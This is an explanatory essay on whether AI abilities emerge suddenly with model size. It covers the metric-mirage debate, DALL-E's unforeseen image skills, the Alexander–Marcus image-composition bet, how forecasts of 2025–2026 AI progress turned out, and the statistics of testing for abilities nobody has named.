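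But Wei and colleagues also found that the model size required for an ability can fall. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. The researchers suggest better training data and design differences as possible reasons. So even a comparison of DALL-E models that differed only in size would have shown just the size needed with OpenAI's data and methods.

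### Jumps created by the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps. A model may improve steadily at each part of a task, but its score can still jump if researchers give credit only for a perfect result.

For example, DALL-E produced a picture of a neon sign reading "backprop", a word with eight letters. If a model draws each letter correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole word right with probability p⁸.

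| Chance that each letter is right | Average number of correct letters | Chance that the whole word is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 7.9 | 92% |

The weakest model gets half of the letters right, but in a test of 100 signs it would have a 68% chance of producing no correct signs. Someone counting only correct signs would probably conclude that it could not write at all. Between the second and third rows, the average number of correct letters per sign rises by less than one, but the share of correct signs more than doubles.

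Selecting the best image makes the rise steeper. Parti's published comparisons show the top-ranked of 16 images for each prompt. "Very Deep Learning" has 16 letters, so a model that gets each letter right 70% of the time would write the whole phrase correctly in 0.3% of images. At 90% per letter, the figure is 19%. The chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one correct sign rises from 5% to 96%. A modest improvement in drawing letters could therefore look like the sudden arrival of writing. (Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.)

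Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On four-digit addition, accuracy appeared to jump as models grew when the whole answer had to be correct. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole-answer accuracy.

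"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps in performance on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

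### Creating a jump in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues then chose metrics that made the performance of vision models appear to jump with size, though they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt changes in such models. They trained small networks of various sizes to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

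"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) showed that the choice of metric can make a vision model's improvement with size look sudden. In transformers that classified handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, while the share of sequences in which the model classified every character correctly rose sharply. The paper also reported a metric-induced jump in networks that recognized handwritten digits.

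A person judging DALL-E's cat sketches may apply a cutoff too. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the general idea as

A(s) = P(Z(s) > τ)

Here s is the model's size, Z is a continuous score and τ is the threshold for success. For the sketch, Z could measure how closely the two cats resemble each other, and τ could be the resemblance needed for a viewer to accept them as the same animal. If most sketches fall just below the threshold, a slightly larger model could turn most failures into successes. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no research on whether human judgment produces such jumps.

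A computer can grade upside-down reflections, so researchers could plot the average error in the lower panel against model size, alongside the share of reflections that people accept. If the share accepted jumped but the error didn't fall abruptly, the jump would likely be explained by people's threshold for accepting an image. If the error also fell abruptly, the model itself had probably changed in some important way.

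### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that real jumps could exist. Their experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, which is a reason to check other claims but does not refute them all. Critics questioned whether a smoother metric is always the right one. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei argued that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. The same could apply to a shop sign, which is of little use to a customer if only seven of its eight letters are correct. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the Stanford team had not explained how to predict which metrics would show a jump, or when.

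Other replies offered evidence of jumps on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language models at different points in training on two collections of exam questions, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve noticeably only once the training loss fell below a certain level. This weakens the claim that harsh scoring explains every jump. It also suggests that training loss may predict performance better than model size does. Henighan and colleagues had found something similar with math problems, where models of different sizes did about equally well if their training loss was the same.

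A network can also be too shallow for a task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, and harder versions of the problem require more. DALL-E's close-ups might need a deeper network than its sketches because close-ups move most patches sideways, but nobody has tested this.

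Chance in training can also produce a sudden jump in ability between model sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained models of the same size, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They tested whether the models could add numbers longer than those they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into a group that did well and a group that did poorly, so progress with size could look smooth or sudden depending on the seeds chosen. Training one DALL-E of each size would not have shown whether a jump was due to chance, and repeated training at 12 billion parameters would have been very expensive.

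By late 2026, the dispute was narrower but still unresolved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. For instance, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Much of this evidence comes from following one model through training, so it does not directly show that abilities jump between finished models of different sizes.

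### Whether jumps can be predicted

A real jump might still be predictable if something measurable changes beforehand. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests this during training, using warning signs to estimate when a model will acquire an ability. The researchers fixed their rules publicly before collecting the data. To measure how often the method gave false alarms, they also trained models that could not acquire the ability because they lacked the necessary data or had an altered network. This is a much stricter test than finding a warning sign after the fact. But it covers only when an ability chosen in advance will appear within a training run, and a method that works there may not work for a larger model that nobody has started to train.

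The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps in ability are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In one of its examples, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, an improvement that had little to do with gradual growth in size. A comparison of model sizes using only the ordinary prompt would have missed it.

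## Forecasts made before and after DALL-E

OpenAI did not anticipate DALL-E's image transformations, but the model did not surprise every reader of the announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI scenario *AI 2027*, shared the news on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *DALL-E by OpenAI* and called the result "not super surprising given GPT-3 and Image GPT". He wanted to see how much a bigger version would improve, especially on Raven's matrices.

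These reactions are compatible because Kokotajlo was commenting on the whole model and OpenAI on one ability. His post doesn't cite an earlier prediction of that ability. Someone can also fail to think of an ability without considering it unlikely.

### Whether the ability was predictable

There is a good case that this kind of ability was predictable. OpenAI presented DALL-E as an extension of GPT-3, which followed written instructions, and Image GPT, which completed partial pictures. Someone who combined the two in 2020 could have reasoned that DALL-E would complete a picture according to a written description. They would have needed little further reasoning to predict that the description could ask for the bottom half to be a sketch of the top half.

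But the same reasoning suggests tasks that DALL-E did badly, such as drawing a particular teapot as broken or solving the hardest Raven's puzzles. It is useful for finding tasks to try, but gives very little idea of which ones will work.

The question is harder to judge in hindsight because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. "Not super surprising" is also too vague to imply a particular probability. Someone who would have given the cat sketch a one-in-five chance could honestly say it afterwards, even though they would have thought failure more likely.

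How surprising DALL-E seems also depends on what it is compared with. Janelle Shane had written about earlier image generators that struggled to draw a recognizable giraffe or only one clock, and on AI Weirdness she called some of DALL-E's robot giraffes "surprisingly competent". DALL-E was a bigger advance over those systems than over GPT-3 and Image GPT combined.

A fair test would have required people to write down possible abilities, with probabilities, before anyone tried the model. A forecaster who gave each of 50 tasks a 20% chance would be well calibrated if 10 of them worked, though those 10 would probably all look obvious afterwards.

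Even after DALL-E was finished, OpenAI's team found some of its abilities by following up earlier results. DALL-E's response to "fisheye lens view" led the team to test whether it could draw reflections, and its close-ups and x-ray pictures led them to test cross-sections and macro photographs.

### A bet on five pictures

A better-documented forecast followed DALL-E 2. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that the model's errors in how objects fit together would disappear with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

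Alexander and his opponent bet $100, on terms set out in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would produce ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had at least one image that was correct in every detail. Gwern, who had blamed CLIP for DALL-E 2's errors, would settle any dispute.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
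|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | Fail (0 of 10 images) | Pass |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | Fail | Pass | Pass (9 of 10) | Pass |
| Digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Fail | Fail | Fail (0 of 10) | Pass |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick | Fail | Fail | Fail (0 of 10) | Pass |
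| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | Fail | Fail | Pass (2 of 10) | Pass |
| Total | 0/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |

(The Imagen and DALL-E 3 results are the outside raters' verdicts.)

Alexander first declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had correctly drawn the scenes with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so the scenes showed robots instead. By his count, Parti got two scenes right and Stable Diffusion got none.

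Many readers disagreed with his grading. Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge AI then had ten of its evaluators judge the Imagen pictures, and only the cat scene clearly passed. The evaluators split evenly on whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

Chen also asked evaluators to guess the prompt from the picture alone, which is a useful check because people who know what a picture is supposed to contain are more likely to see it. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, and people took the raven's key for a cane, an umbrella or a donut. When 20 evaluators compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E's without knowing which was which, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two. Imagen's advantage was therefore smaller than in Alexander's scoring, which gave Imagen 3/5 and DALL-E 0/5, and he withdrew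 his claim.

In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer systems. DALL-E 3 passed two scenes, and none of Midjourney's 50 images was correct. Prediction market users had given a 62% chance that Chen would declare Alexander the winner for 2023, and some reacted angrily. One wrong forecast at 62% is little evidence against the forecasters, since well-calibrated forecasts at that level should be wrong 38% of the time.

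Another batch of images might also have changed the score. If DALL-E 3's true success rate on the farmer was 20%, it would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. On a scene with a true success rate of 10%, it would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

Grading was still a problem in late 2024. Alexander judged that Google's Imagen 3 had rendered three scenes correctly, enough to win the bet, but he could not reach Chen to confirm the result. The forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four as correct.

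GPT-4o settled the bet on 1 June 2025 by producing all five scenes. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander reports that GPT-4o got every scene on the first try. If this means one image per scene, a model with a 50% success rate on each scene would get all five right only 3% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably more reliable than that on these prompts.

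Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and twice declared victory without consulting him. Alexander apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

Alexander also tried a harder prompt that combined several of the scenes. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. GPT-4o got close but made mistakes.

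Readers reworded the prompt, in one case with ChatGPT, and argued about the results in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. They disagreed about whether the ball was red and whether the raven was holding the key or just had it stuck to its beak. Alexander compared the problem to trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He expected models to improve once they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue.

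### Marcus's objections

Alexander's confidence came partly from Gary Marcus's lists of mistakes by language models. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he ran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed on a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right. He then tried six that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6. He concluded that such failures usually disappear within a year or two.

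Marcus replied that the specific prompts mattered less than the general weakness behind them. His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could not have noticed anything the new model did worse. This is a serious flaw when outputs are random, because a model that gets each prompt right half the time will seem to fix about half of its old failures when rerun. Davis found a smaller improvement across all the questions from his and Marcus's GPT-3 article, and some answers got worse. Marcus did agree that correct answers had become more likely between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

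Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. He published probabilities on Astral Codex Ten, including a 66% chance that, before 2030, a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He gave a 40% chance that the first AI widely accepted as human-level would need no further major change of approach. People can score these forecasts later, though they may disagree about what counts as embarrassing or major.

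After Alexander prematurely claimed victory, Marcus (2022) raised several statistical objections in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* Alexander had used only five prompts, allowed ten attempts at each, and reported a win after trying several models. He had also ignored Winoground, a much larger test built on captions that differ only in word order.

The ten attempts are a bigger problem than they may seem. Imagine a model that draws all the right objects but arranges them at random, and suppose each scene involves three independent choices between two arrangements. Each image is then correct with probability 1/8. The chance of at least one correct image in ten is

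1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

and the chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is about 88%. A model that ignored how the objects were related could therefore have won the bet. DALL-E 2 did worse because it favored familiar arrangements, such as lipstick on the astronaut. The objection has much less force against GPT-4o, since the random model would get all five scenes right on single attempts only once in 32,768 tries.

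Alexander accepted that five examples justify only limited confidence, and said he had claimed only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough. Vitor, too, came to think that counting the best of ten made the task too easy.

In their final exchange, Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but objected to the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers might have trained models on them or on similar examples. He also found new failures within minutes. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked it to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

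Alexander answered that GPT-4o could handle new prompts of about the same difficulty, and that he had already acknowledged its failures on harder ones. He seems to be right about the new prompts. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene with a scientist holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. A commenter on Alexander's post also got a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy, a variation on one of Marcus's old examples. Memorized prompts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

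Marcus is right that success on five prompts is far from mastery. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports mixed results on other prompts that had failed before. ChatGPT correctly drew a violin without a bridge in July 2025, after including the bridge in all three attempts in November 2024. But when asked for a coffee cup with many holes, it drew the cup full, even though the coffee would have leaked out immediately.

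Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and offered Alexander another bet. The low scores on GenOlympiad's difficult prompts in October 2026 suggest that the prediction was still on track.

### What a single bet can show

The result is good evidence against Vitor's view. Suppose someone had given Alexander an 80% chance of winning if ordinary progress could fix these errors, and a 10% chance if the fix required human-level AI. After the win, that person should multiply their odds that ordinary progress is enough by eight.

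The bet does much less to settle the argument between Alexander and Marcus. Alexander would also have won if developers had fixed the publicly known failures while a more general weakness remained. A test that could distinguish their views would have used many more prompts, of varying difficulty, and kept them unpublished until the deadline.

Alexander won his bet by the deadline, but DALL-E 2's problems lasted much longer than the few months he had expected. He had also predicted that DALL-E 3 would be much bigger but "otherwise basically no different" and would solve them all. DALL-E 3 passed only two of the bet's scenes. The bet put no limits on how developers could improve a model, so his win does not show that size alone was enough.

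Both men also knew from the start which pictures the model would have to draw, whereas nobody had given DALL-E's developers a list that included the cat sketch.

### Three forecasting problems

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argue that developers can use scaling laws to predict a large model's average loss but not its abilities, since performance on a single task can change much more abruptly. They compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

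One of their examples is Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The later work on metrics makes such examples weaker evidence of sudden changes inside a model, but someone planning to use Gopher would still have wanted to know about the 60% score.

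Ganguli and colleagues also argue that, even without jumps in ability, a model that accepts almost any input may have abilities that remain unknown "until an input happens to be provided" that brings them out. In AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, players found inputs that got the model to discuss any topic, which gave them access to its full range of abilities. Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models as recommendation systems, a use researchers had rarely studied. Larger models did better, despite very little explicit training data for the task.

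These arguments concern three different things that a forecaster might want to know:

| Question | Main evidence available beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What will the model's loss be? | A curve fitted to smaller models | The image-token loss measured by Henighan and colleagues |
| How well will it do on a known task? | Earlier scores and their trend | Alexander's five scenes |
| Which untested tasks will it be able to do? | Analogies and experiments with similar models | DALL-E's image transformations |

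Forecasters can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, someone could predict DALL-E's loss to two decimal places without anticipating that it could draw a cat on a postage stamp. The episode is mainly evidence about the third question, since OpenAI had no earlier success rate to extrapolate.

### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Most scored forecasts concern known tasks and economic measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed predictions by 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

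| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score about 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
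| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on some benchmarks, but they overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified and greatly overestimated public concern. They underestimated revenue and progress in cybersecurity.

Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. They had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was enough for the higher rating. The forecasters were thinking about the wrong ability, as happened with DALL-E.

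Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. In a later post there, she explained that by February 2026 her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

Kokotajlo, who had found DALL-E unsurprising, later overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. In July 2026, as more data came in, they raised their estimate of the speed to about 75%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February, so the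 figure depends on how they combine the predictions.

The largest recent errors were underestimates. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year early.

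Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd may also have expected too much revenue, since his median forecast for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

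The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

His title is a little too strong as a general rule, because the Epoch AI survey and *AI 2027* include clear overestimates. The two FrontierMath forecasts also show how much accuracy depends on the forecaster. The survey's median for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, and it was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026.

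Todd partly blames his errors on misreading low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks small, but if performance is improving steadily on a logarithmic scale, that rise represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters can use this only when somebody has measured the low score, and none of these records covers abilities that nobody had thought to measure.

### Testing for abilities nobody has named

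If forecasters can't list a model's abilities in advance, developers have to look for them after training. The chance of finding one depends on several things. Let a be the chance that testers think of the task at all, and m the number of wordings they try. A share w of possible wordings can bring out the ability, and with such a wording each sample succeeds with probability p. If testers generate k samples per wording, and the attempts are independent, then

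P(found) = a · {1 − [1 − w(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)]ᵐ}

Suppose one prompt wording in ten works, and a working wording succeeds in 20% of images. Testers who think of the task and generate one image have a 2% chance of seeing the model do it. If they try 20 wordings and generate ten images for each, their chance rises to 85%. But if there is only a 50% chance that they think of the task, their overall chance falls to 42%, and extra samples cannot raise it above 50%.

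Developers therefore need to test a broad range of tasks, including ones unrelated to the model's intended use, and let outsiders with different interests do the same. They should also follow up surprising successes, as OpenAI did when it moved from fisheye views to reflections. But if testers try 300 tasks chosen at random from those that users will attempt, and see no dangerous results, the true share of dangerous results could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 10,000 in a million requests.

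For tasks that matter, testers also need to put effort into elicitation, because a single sample from a single prompt is a poor test of a model as sensitive to wording as Veo 3.

Reports should include success rates along with the number of wordings and samples. DALL-E 3 passed on both the cat and the farmer under the rules of Alexander's bet, although nine of the cat images were correct and only two of the farmer images were. Readers could see this difference because Surge AI published both numbers. A low success rate can also be an early sign of a developing ability. Veo 2 solved only a few mazes, and Veo 3 did much better.

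A single failed prompt should lower a tester's estimate of the model's ability only slightly. In the same example, suppose a tester who has thought of the task believes there is a 50% chance that the model can do it. That estimate should fall to about 49% after one failed image, and to about 13% after 200 failures spread over 20 wordings.
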